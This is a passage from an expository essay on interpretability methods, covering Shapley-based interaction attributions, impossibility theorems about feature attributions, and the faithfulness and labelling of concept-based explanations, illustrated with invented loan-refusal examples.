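A test with a modified trolley problem comes closer to that. The trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the failure to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a joint effect of those two words with "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing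 all four words with synonyms cut the failure rate to almost zero. This is good evidence that the model was reacting to the familiar form of the puzzle. However, the test used only one prompt, and replacing four words changes a prompt more than replacing two.

In another example, Kang and colleagues asked a model to answer a question using 128 sentences. The strongest three-sentence interaction SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. This makes the explanation plausible, but the model could have reached the answer in another way. Their removal tests are stronger evidence because they measure how the model's output changes when parts of the input are hidden. On long inputs, hiding the words or sentences that SPEX identified changed the output more than hiding those that single-word methods identified.

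SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for an input with a hundred parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important interactions usually contain smaller important ones. In twenty texts and captioned images, dropping one member from an important interaction left another important interaction more than 80% of the time on average. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, trains a collection of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one condition at a time.

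Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a regression method that gives each word a single weight. Butler and colleagues chose LASSO for the comparison because SHAP had done much worse in earlier tests, with an R² below zero. This means that someone who added up the SHAP values to predict the output for a half-hidden text would do worse than someone who always guessed the average. SHAP can score this badly even when its values are calculated correctly, because Shapley values give most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, and random hiding almost never produces these in a long text.

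The newest method, ProxySHAP, also uses a substitute model but calculates Shapley interactions from its trees much faster. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, and ProxySHAP works with more than a thousand features. An optional second step corrects for the difference between the substitute and the real model. Thies and colleagues recommend this step mainly for fewer than 30 features, because with more features and larger groups it can add more error than it removes. For long prompts, the results therefore usually describe the substitute model, so an overseer needs to know how closely it matches the real one.

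Random hiding is also poorly suited to finding rare triggers. If a model misbehaves only when ten particular words are all present, about one random set in a thousand will keep all ten, so the behaviour would appear about twice in 2,000 model calls. Good predictions on the other 1,998 prompts would not reassure a safety team looking for such a trigger.

### Can overseers read the result?

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full list in two of their tasks. That is a tiny fraction of the possible interactions, but far more than a loan officer or judge can weigh in a single decision. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores, and Kang and colleagues say that reviewing them by hand can be slow.

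Some of the difficulty comes from how the method represents interactions. If any one of five concepts is enough for a refusal, a person can state the rule in one sentence, but the method needs 31 dividends of equal size with alternating signs. ProxySPEX can convert its results to a different index, designed for "or" relationships, that would need only one term. But that index would make a rule requiring all five concepts look complicated, so software would have to choose the form that suits each interaction.

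An overseer with a specific question doesn't need the whole list of dividends. To see whether the neighbourhood affected the loan decision, they need only the dividends that include it, which are 0.20 with debt and 0.10 with debt and late payments. These add up to 0.30, the effect of removing the neighbourhood. Two model runs would have given the same total, but wouldn't have shown that the address counts against applicants only if they have heavy debt. A regulator could then check whether other indebted applicants from that neighbourhood are treated the same way.

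Interaction terms are most useful for this kind of follow-up. A reviewer can start with the shares, use residuals or single removals to see where the shares mislead, and then ask for the joint effects of the concepts in dispute. This is manageable for a few dozen named concepts, but if the concepts are the words of a thousand-word prompt, someone first has to choose which interactions to show the reviewer. A list of the largest ones may leave out a small effect of a protected attribute that decides the outcome for applicants near the threshold.

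## What do the axioms guarantee, and what do impossibility theorems rule out?

The difficulties with reference cases, impossible applicants and joint effects don't violate any of the four axioms. All four still held when changing the reference cases cut the neighbourhood's share to 0, and when a concept the model never read got credit, as in the y² example. The axioms constrain only how the method divides differences in v, so an attribution can be "unique" and "fair" in their sense and still misrepresent how the model behaves.

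### Does a reason have to add up?

Efficiency makes sense when partners divide a profit, because all the money has to go to somebody. A refusal score doesn't have to be divided among concepts. Kumar and colleagues also argue that people don't explain events by dividing them among causes, and they use an example from the philosophy of explanation. A species of beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. When asked why one beetle has long wings and another doesn't, people prefer to mention the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was necessary on its own.

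For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives the temperature 2/3 of the credit and each mutation 1/6, the same shares as in Shapley's glove market. Ranking the temperature first agrees with what people would say. But efficiency requires the shares to add up to 1, and a third of the credit goes to the two mutations, even though the outcome would have been the same with only one of them. This matters mainly to readers who treat every share as a reason, rather than those who look only at the top of the list.

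Linearity is harder to justify. Kumar and colleagues point out that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity, which is part of linearity, "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. But additivity does make each feature's share reflect its weight in a linear model. Without it, a rule could give nothing to features with no effect and split the total equally among the others, regardless of their weights.

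The Shapley value gives the same uninformative result for a model that multiplies its features. Suppose the output is the product of three independent features, each of which averages 0. The value function v stays at 0 until all three features are present, so each feature gets a third of the output, whatever its value. If the features are 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each share is 1/3. But raising the first feature by 1 would add 0.1 to the output, while the same increase in the second would add 1 and in the third would add 10. Equal shares are defensible in one sense, because setting any of the features to its average would bring the output to 0, but they don't help someone decide which feature to change.

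Even with a single feature, where there is nothing to divide, a share can mislead someone about how changing the feature would affect the score. Kumar and colleagues consider a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 across the population with a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and a person with x = 1 scores 2, so x gets a share of 2. Someone who sees this large positive share, and knows that 1 is above average, may conclude that raising x further would raise the score. But the score is already at its peak, and at x = 2 it would fall to 1.

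### Inferring the model's behaviour from its shares

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem extends to every attribution method that meets two conditions. The first is efficiency, which they call completeness. The second is a form of linearity. If the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the case.

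The theorem builds on their idea of testing one hypothesis about the model against a rival. Suppose an applicant who earns $30,000 wants to know how a small pay rise would change the refusal score. One hypothesis is that the score rises with income near $30,000, and the other is that it falls. The applicant sees only the attribution and uses some rule, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis.

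Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. An applicant who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. One who always rejects the first hypothesis has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Guessing always gives a total of 1, and the theorem states that no rule for reading the attribution can do better:

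$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around the applicant's value, and at least one reference case must lie outside the part of that interval the question is about, such as a training case with a sufficiently different income. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

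The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. In the following invented illustration, all three models use only income, so every other feature gets 0, and the single reference applicant earns $60,000. By efficiency, the attribution for income is the score at $30,000 minus the score at $60,000.

| Model | Score at $25,000 | Score at $30,000 | Score at $35,000 | Score at $60,000 | Share for income |
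|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

A rise of $5,000 would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but the attributions are identical. Models A and C treat the applicant the same at every income up to $35,000, but their attributions differ because income's share depends on the score at $60,000, which is irrelevant to the applicant's question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that infinitely many such pairs exist for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart.

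Asking about a smaller change in income doesn't help, because the share still depends on the distant reference. If the change is small enough, an overseer can answer the question with the model's slope at the applicant's income, which is one of the oldest and simplest attributions. For this purpose, the slope is more reliable than methods with better axioms.

### How often does the sign mislead?

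The theorem concerns the worst case, and a method that fails for some peculiar model might work for most. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examine a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1. Suppose n = 2 and the reference values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.5. If a = 1, the output is 0 and the average output over the reference values is 0.5, so x gets a share of −0.5, even though a slight increase in x would raise the output. The share has the wrong sign in this way for every a between 0.5 and 2, or about 29% of the models.

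Their general result is that the sign is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. The proposition as printed requires only that the average of xⁿ over the reference cases lies between 1/2 and 1, but the result also needs something like the zero average in this example. With n = 2 and a single reference case at x = 0.8, the sign would be wrong for only about 2% of the models, because that reference is close to the case being explained and the share therefore measures roughly the kind of change the user is asking about.

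Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real models behave better by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three were sets of small images. For each network, they took 20 test cases, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. They then checked if attributions could predict whether raising the feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

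SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On some of the tables, the slope and two other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better. On images, no method did much better than guessing. The image features were single pixels, so this part of the experiment provides little evidence about concepts.

Some of the failure on the first task comes from the rule used to interpret the shares, which predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever its share exceeded some threshold. Suppose a model's output rises steadily with income. Someone who earns less than average then gets a negative share for income, even though earning more would raise their output. A reader who knows that the person's income is below average can correct for this, but the experiment's rule could not. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because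 other researchers interpret attributions this way, so the result is a fair warning about common practice, but it doesn't show how well a more careful reader would do. The theorem doesn't have this limitation, because it covers every possible rule.

### Asking the model directly

A user who can run the model doesn't have to infer its behaviour from an attribution. To find out whether the output responds to a feature near a given case, Bilodeau and colleagues propose trying n random values of that feature and seeing whether the output ever changes. This test never accuses a model that ignores the feature. If the model is smooth, meaning that its output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the feature, the probability of catching a model that does respond is

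$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

where δ is the width of the range tested and ε is the smallest change in output that counts. A smooth model can't hide a response of size ε in an extremely narrow part of the range, so random values soon find it. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a smallest change of 0.01, five runs of the model would catch it about 92% of the time. Exact Shapley shares for ten concepts need 1,024 coalition scores and can't offer a similar guarantee. Smoothness doesn't rescue the shares either, because the theorem still holds when all the possible models are smooth.

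The number of runs needed rises steeply when a user tests several features at once. To learn whether a model responds to any change in ten pixels where an X-ray might carry a watermark, a user would need about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. The guarantee also requires a known L, which a model made of decision trees doesn't have because its output jumps. An auditor can still query such a model, and any change in the output proves that the model responds to the feature. But if the output doesn't change, the auditor can't use the formula to calculate how likely it is that the test missed a response.

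### Concepts that are only present or absent

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for features that vary continuously, and they expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values. Such features include income and the strength of a concept inside a neural network, such as the activation of an SAE feature. But many concepts in an audit have only two values. A prompt either says that the user is a woman or doesn't, so there is no distant value at which the model could behave differently.

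For a model that uses only one such concept, the share is exactly right. If the concept is absent from the reference, its share is the score with the concept minus the score without it, which is the concept effect. The construction with incomes of $30,000 and $60,000 therefore has no counterpart here. With two or more concepts, however, joint effects can do the same damage. Here are two invented models for an applicant with heavy debt and late payments:

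| Concepts present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Late payments | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In both models, debt has a share of 0.20 and late payments have a share of 0. Removing the applicant's debt lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.10 in the first model but raises it from 0.30 to 0.50 in the second. An overseer can't tell from the shares which will happen. Unless the share is very large, an overseer who knows nothing about the model is therefore no better off than with a continuous feature. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and there are two concepts, a share above 0.5 guarantees that removing the concept lowers the score. With ten concepts, the share would have to exceed 0.9 to guarantee this.

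Knowledge about the model makes the shares more useful. If the concepts act independently, each share equals the concept effect. If a concept doesn't lower the score in any coalition, as with the neighbourhood in the original loan table, a positive share gives the right direction. Lenders sometimes build models that can respond to a feature in only one direction. That would guarantee that the share's direction is right, but the direction would already be known before anyone calculated the share. An exact, interventional share that isn't zero still shows that the model uses the concept.

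### Credit for a feature that could not have mattered

Another line of criticism compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) base this definition on sufficient sets of features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

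One would hope that irrelevant features get a share of 0 and relevant ones do not. The smallest counterexample has only two features and comes from *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025). Rescaled to look like refusal scores, it is as follows:

| Past bankruptcy | Lives in the neighbourhood | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.20 |
| no | yes | 1.00 |
| yes | no | 0.80 |
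| yes | yes | 0.80 |

An applicant with a bankruptcy who lives in the neighbourhood scores 0.80. The bankruptcy alone guarantees that score, so the neighbourhood is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation averages over all four combinations of the two features, counting them as equally common. The average score is 0.70 when nothing is known, 0.80 given the bankruptcy, 0.90 given the neighbourhood and 0.80 given both. The bankruptcy adds 0.10 if it comes first and −0.10 if it comes second, so its share, the average of the two, is 0. The neighbourhood adds 0.20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is 0.10. The irrelevant feature therefore gets all the credit, even though the bankruptcy alone guarantees the score.

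Changing the reference doesn't necessarily help. If the reference is a single applicant who has no bankruptcy and lives elsewhere, the bankruptcy gets 0.20 and the neighbourhood gets 0.40. The problem can also occur without graded scores. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a model with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, in which the irrelevant feature has a share of 0.17 and the three relevant ones have −0.12 each.

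The same paper proves that models of this kind exist for any number of features from four upwards. The problem therefore isn't limited to toy examples, but the proof doesn't establish how common it is. For four features, it guarantees only that at least one of the 65,536 possible functions ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva call their minimums fairly loose, and after searching functions of three and four features they describe the various mismatches as "not at all uncommon". Even so, a count of all possible functions gives little idea of how often trained models behave like this.

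The natural reply is that relevance concerns one prediction, whereas a share also depends on how the model treats other applicants. The bank's model does use the neighbourhood, because an applicant without a bankruptcy scores 0.20 outside it and 1.00 inside it. A regulator would therefore be right to read the share of 0.10 as evidence that the model uses addresses. But if the applicant reads it as a reason for their own score and moves house, they will still score 0.80.

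Huang and Marques-Silva mention a similar reply to earlier criticisms, that some methods aim to rank features by importance rather than find sufficient sets. They answer that the early papers on Shapley explanations said a feature with no influence on a prediction would get 0. That is a fair complaint about how people have presented the method, but "influence on the prediction" can mean either that the feature matters somewhere in the model or that it matters for this applicant, and the dummy axiom supports only the first meaning.

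Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function, so they replace it and keep the Shapley formula. Their v is 1 if the features in a coalition are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always gets 0. In the example, the bankruptcy gets 1 and the neighbourhood gets 0, which reverses the original ranking even though both calculations satisfy all the axioms.

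The replacement's shares are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Checking every possible input is impractical for a large model, so the published program checks only a sample, and a set that is sufficient in the sample may not be sufficient for the model. On tabular data and handwritten digits, Marques-Silva and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the new rankings and those from the SHAP software. They take this as evidence against SHAP, but one would expect the same result if the two methods measure different things.

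### Rankings that survive retraining

A more recent theorem concerns what happens when a developer trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask for a ranking of features with three properties:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
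- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

Here, a ranking is "faithful" if it agrees with the attributions, even if the attributions misdescribe the model. Calling a ranking "complete" does not mean that the shares add up.

Suppose that heavy debt and late payments are strongly correlated, and that training can produce one model in which debt has the larger attribution and another in which late payments do. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say debt. A stable ranking must then put debt first for both models. But a faithful ranking must put late payments first for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The proof doesn't use Shapley's formula, so it applies to any attribution method.

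The impossibility result therefore applies only if training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property and explain how it arises in gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on debt, it also captures most of what late payments could have contributed, so later trees gain less from splitting on late payments. Small random differences in training can determine which feature is used first. In a random forest, each tree trains separately, so these differences tend to average out.

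If two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data, each has an even chance of ranking above the other. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. The size of the effect is less certain. Their theory predicts that with a correlation of 0.9, boosted trees will split on the favoured feature about 5.3 times as often as on the other, but in their simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. It is also unclear how different two features must be for their ranking to be stable. For the same correlation and the same moderate difference in true effect, the order flipped between models 48% of the time in one set of simulations and never in another.

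A proposed remedy called DASH trains many models with different random seeds, averages their attributions, and reports a tie between features that the average can't separate. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two correlated features flipped 18.7% of the time with single models and 3.7% with averages over 25 models. A method that left features with overlapping confidence intervals unranked had a slightly lower flip rate, 3.1%, but ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs.

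The closer the two features' average attributions are, the more models are needed. Keeping flips below 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference between the two attributions and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. For the closest pair in a breast cancer dataset, Δ was about 0.15σ, which requires about 120 models.

Averaging also changes what the attribution describes. If the bank's deployed model relies on debt and barely uses late payments, but half of the retrained models do the opposite, DASH reports a tie. The tie accurately describes the training procedure but not the model that refused the applicant. Caraker and colleagues recognise this difference and suggest that people debugging a deployed model use its own attributions, with a warning about instability. Yet they recommend that lenders use the tie in refusal notices, naming income and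 the ratio of debt to income as joint reasons. Such a notice would be stable, but it could give an applicant a reason that played almost no part in the decision.

They also conclude that when a stand-in for a protected attribute is correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance, an audit based on a single model is a coin flip. This applies to a regulator who wants to judge a lender's training procedure from one model, but not to one who wants to judge the model the lender actually uses. Two auditors who examine that model with the same reference cases will get the same shares, apart from sampling error. If the lender retrains the model and it now relies on address instead of income, the attribution should change. The instability matters to a regulator mainly because lenders retrain their models, so an audit of one model may not apply to the next.

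## Do the named concepts capture what the model computes?

The theorems on Shapley values take the list of concepts as given. Only listed concepts can receive credit, so if the model relies on something that isn't on the list, the attribution must either assign its credit to listed concepts or omit it.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, giving low earners a refusal score of 0.50 and everyone else 0.10. Half of all applicants live in one neighbourhood, where 80% have low incomes, compared with 20% elsewhere. An auditor's list of concepts includes the neighbourhood but not income. A low earner from the neighbourhood scores 0.50, which is 0.20 above the average. The conditional value function attributes 0.12 of this difference to the neighbourhood, because its residents score 0.42 on average, and leaves the remaining 0.08 unattributed to any listed concept. With the interventional function,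 and the income field left as it is, the score is 0.50 whether or not the neighbourhood counts as present. The neighbourhood correctly gets 0, but the starting score already includes the effect of income, so the attributions don't show that effect to the auditor.

A missing concept can also reduce the listed concepts' shares to 0. For the model that answers "yes" when an odd number of coin-flip concepts are true, leaving one of them off the list gives a ConceptSHAP completeness score of 0. Every listed concept then gets a share of 0, even though the model uses them all. Readers can at least take a low completeness score as a warning. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the concepts make sense to people, as Yeh and colleagues point out. When they don't, Yeh and colleagues suggest, the model may be relying on other concepts that are hard to explain.

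Lists of concepts are usually incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that labelling concepts is expensive and that nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. For example, a list for classifying animals that omits "scales" can't account for how a model recognises reptiles. Automatic methods for finding concepts haven't solved the problem, since models restricted to those concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks.

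### The same model with a different list

Analysts can divide the same information into concepts in several ways, even when their list leaves nothing out. One analyst might combine late payments and the neighbourhood into a single concept, "local payment risk". In the original loan table, debt adds 0.20 if it is added before the merged concept and 0.70 if it is added after, so its share is the average, 0.45. The merged concept gets 0.35, which is less than the 0.367 that its two parts got separately. Another analyst might split the debt into a car loan and a card balance, neither of which counts as heavy debt on its own.

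| List of concepts | Debt | Late payments | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate concepts | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.133 |
| Late payments and neighbourhood merged | 0.450 | 0.350 for both | |
| Debt split into two loans | 0.517 for both | 0.192 | 0.092 |

The differences arise because Shapley values split each joint effect equally among the concepts that produce it. The three original concepts together produce an effect of 0.10, and debt gets a third of it. After the merger, only two concepts share that effect, so debt gets half. Splitting debt into two loans reduces the neighbourhood's share by almost a third, because its joint effects are now divided among more concepts, although the model treats addresses exactly as before. The axioms hold for each list of concepts and don't help to choose between lists.

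*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports a similar effect in real data when an analyst records race as one group against all the rest instead of as several categories. The average share for race fell under every such grouping. With "white" against everyone else, the average fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. Each version of the data had its own newly trained classifier, so part of the change may reflect a different model. The loan example shows that the shares can change even when the model stays the same.

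### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

If the concepts and their weights capture what the model computes, they should be enough to reproduce its output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) define faithfulness this way in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They call an explanation completely faithful if a "surrogate", a rule that computes an output from the explanation, matches the model on every input.

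The test depends heavily on the surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja argue that it should be simple, because it stands for the mental calculation a reader does to predict the model's output from the explanation. It should also use the importance scores the reader sees, and the comparison should cover all the model's outputs, not just the top class. ConceptSHAP's completeness score meets none of these requirements. It relies on a trained translator, ignores the importance scores when it rebuilds the output, and checks only whether the top class is right.

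Their alternative is called SURF, for Surrogate Faithfulness. For each class i, it multiplies the strength of each concept by the concept's importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,p_{i,k}$$

Here p is how strongly the input shows concept k, α is the importance the explanation gives that concept for class i, and ŷ is the rebuilt score. The formula needs no training. SURF then compares the rebuilt scores with the real ones, both directly and after converting them to probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the test images. It is 0 if the two sets match and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

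To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The model was an image classifier for 101 kinds of object. Its last layer computes each class score by measuring how far an image's internal representation lies in a certain direction. The first explanation used these directions and their true weights, so it was perfect. The second kept the directions but had random importances, and the third was random throughout. The table also includes the measure that comes with ICE, an earlier concept method. "Agreement" is how often the rebuilt output has the same top class as the model.

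| Explanation | Agreement, ConceptSHAP's measure | Agreement, ICE's measure | Agreement, SURF | Probability error, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random throughout | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ConceptSHAP's measure rated the random concepts far above the perfect ones. Its translator has about a million adjustable weights, apparently enough to recover the class from random directions. The perfect concepts scored 9.0% because training failed to find a translator that reproduces the class scores exactly, although one exists. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the translator with a different objective, all three explanations scored about 6%. The random concepts' lead therefore depends on training details, but neither version gave the perfect explanation a high score. The total that ConceptSHAP divides among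 the concepts may thus depend more on the translator than on the concepts.

The middle row also shows why agreement on the top class is a weak test. With random importances, the rebuilt output almost always had the right top class but badly wrong probabilities.

### How seven methods did

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that find concepts automatically, allowing each five concepts per output. These are the results for the object classifier:

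| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Agreement on top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | training for completeness | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | non-negative matrix factorisation | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | groups of directions | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | groups of directions, from image segments | 0.384 | 99.7% |
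| SAE | sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

ConceptSHAP's error of 0.882 is practically the same as the fully random explanation's. On a second task, predicting attributes of faces, its rebuilt answers were right 51.0% of the time, no better than chance. The sparse autoencoder did best on objects, but its explanations still misplaced about a fifth of the probability. On a third task, estimating people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanations missed the model's answer by 3.67 years on average. The model's own age estimates were off by 5.14 years, according to the appendix of the 2025 preprint of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*.

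The appendix repeats the object test on two other image networks. The sparse autoencoder again had the lowest error on both, but its error on VGG11 was 0.567. Adding concepts didn't reliably reduce the errors either. ConceptSHAP, ICE, CRAFT and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off.

Some methods had seemed faithful in earlier work because they counted a residual, the part of the internal representation left over after the named concepts. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the model's class scores by including the residual, but the explanation given to users omits it because nobody can interpret it. Kumar and Ahuja set it to zero for MCD and HU-MCD, which is fair to a reader who sees only the named concepts. Steerling-8B does show readers its unnamed remainder.

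The benchmark is strong evidence against treating these explanations as summaries of the output, but it doesn't settle whether Shapley shares are faithful. It tested only vision models, and SURF works only on the last layer, where concepts map linearly to the output. More importantly, ConceptSHAP's shares divide up accuracy over many images. They aren't meant as weights in a sum and can't show that a concept counts against a class, so even shares that divided accuracy perfectly could fail this test.

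The way ConceptSHAP was adapted may also have hurt its result. Kumar and Ahuja used a modified third-party version of the code, found one set of 100 concepts for all classes, and kept the five with the largest shares for each class. The rebuilt score left out the other 95 concepts and their credit. But a reader who sees five concepts with five numbers will probably combine them much as SURF does, so the result is still a fair warning about how people are likely to use the list.

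A perfect SURF score would not be enough for an overseer either. In the perfect explanation above, each class has a single concept, which is the class's own direction. For the bank, such an explanation would attribute a refusal to the strength of the "refusal" concept. Kumar and Ahuja recommend pairing their measure with a separate check that people can understand the concepts.

### Concepts that carry more than their name

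Concept bottleneck models can use information that their named concepts leave out, even though their second stage receives only estimates of those concepts. An estimate is usually a number between 0 and 1, and its exact value can carry other information. Suppose the bank's first stage estimates only "heavy debt" and "late payments". For people with heavy debt, its debt estimate is 0.70 if they live outside the neighbourhood and 0.90 if they live in it. Both estimates are accurate, because anything above 0.50 counts as "yes". But the second stage can use the difference to give those who also have late payments a score of 0.60 if they live outside the neighbourhood and 0.90 if they live in it. A Shapley attribution would credit the extra 0.30 to debt and late payments, and the neighbourhood wouldn't appear.

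Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms and propose a score for each. In concepts-task leakage, the estimate of a concept reveals more about the final label than the concept's true value does, and in interconcept leakage, it reveals more about another concept. The debt estimate in the bank's model leaks the address, which isn't one of the listed concepts, so only the concepts-task score could detect it.

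Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't harm the model's predictions. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its estimate of "young" and uses it to predict that a person is male. One way to detect leakage is to predict the label from only the concepts that should be least relevant to it. If the predictions are still good, the concepts carry information that their names don't describe.

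However, a low leakage score doesn't prove that the concepts explain the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both scores for four designs. An ordinary bottleneck model had a concepts-task score of 0.052, the worst design had 0.108, and a design called ECBM had 0.002. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the label from the image and hardly needs its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable, and calls it benign if the additional information stays separate from the part of the representation that holds the named concept. With only 22 concepts for identifying bird species, a model that prevented leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed units was correct 73.3% of the time, and its accuracy still rose when someone supplied the correct values of the named concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five largest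 weights for each species were also among the five largest in the model without leakage, compared with 4.5 between two versions of the model without leakage.

This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it gives less support to an explanation that lists only the 22 names. Many small weights on 500 unnamed units can add up to a large effect even if none of them reaches the top five, and the accuracy gap of 26 percentage points suggests that these units matter a great deal. An analyst could treat the unnamed units as one more player. The overseer could then see from its Shapley share how much credit went to unnamed information.

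### Where the labels come from

The concepts discussed so far had names that were correct, or at least clearly defined. In practice someone has to name each direction or unit, and the result depends on the examples used. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied the same explanation methods to one scene classifier, using two different sets of labelled images. The leading concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with one set, but were "plaything" and "road" with the other.

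A method that names a model's individual units gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units when it used two different sets of labelled images. It called one unit "pool table" with the first set and "horse" with the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues also learned a direction for each of 32 concepts from each set. The directions identified their concepts fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, and unrelated directions would average about 0. If such directions become the players in a Shapley calculation, two audits may both report on "dog" but be measuring almost entirely different players. Dogs appeared in 12% of the images in one set and 0.5% in the other, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences of this kind cause the mismatch. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data.

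They also found that concepts were often harder to recognise than the classes they supposedly explained. One method explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", but linear detectors did worse on each of these than the scene classifier did on bathrooms. This makes it doubtful that the classifier first finds a shower and then infers a bathroom. A large network might recognise showers better than a linear detector does, but the result is still a good reason to ask for evidence that the model represents a concept before crediting that concept with influencing its decisions.

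### How well do labels of SAE features hold up?

Language models usually write the labels for sparse autoencoder features and often grade them too. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to check the labels of 16,384 features from the language model Gemma-2-9B. The experts judged that the labels adequately explained only 45% to 51% of the features. Most of the rest were noisy, with no coherent pattern in the texts that activated them, so a better label could not have helped.

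These percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final verdict on only about 90 to 110 features, and a classifier extended their verdicts to the rest with much lower accuracy. The comparison with automatic grading used 233 features that the experts had examined, and one of the paper's authors decided the reference answers. When graded by automatic scores alone, 58% of the noisy features counted as well explained.

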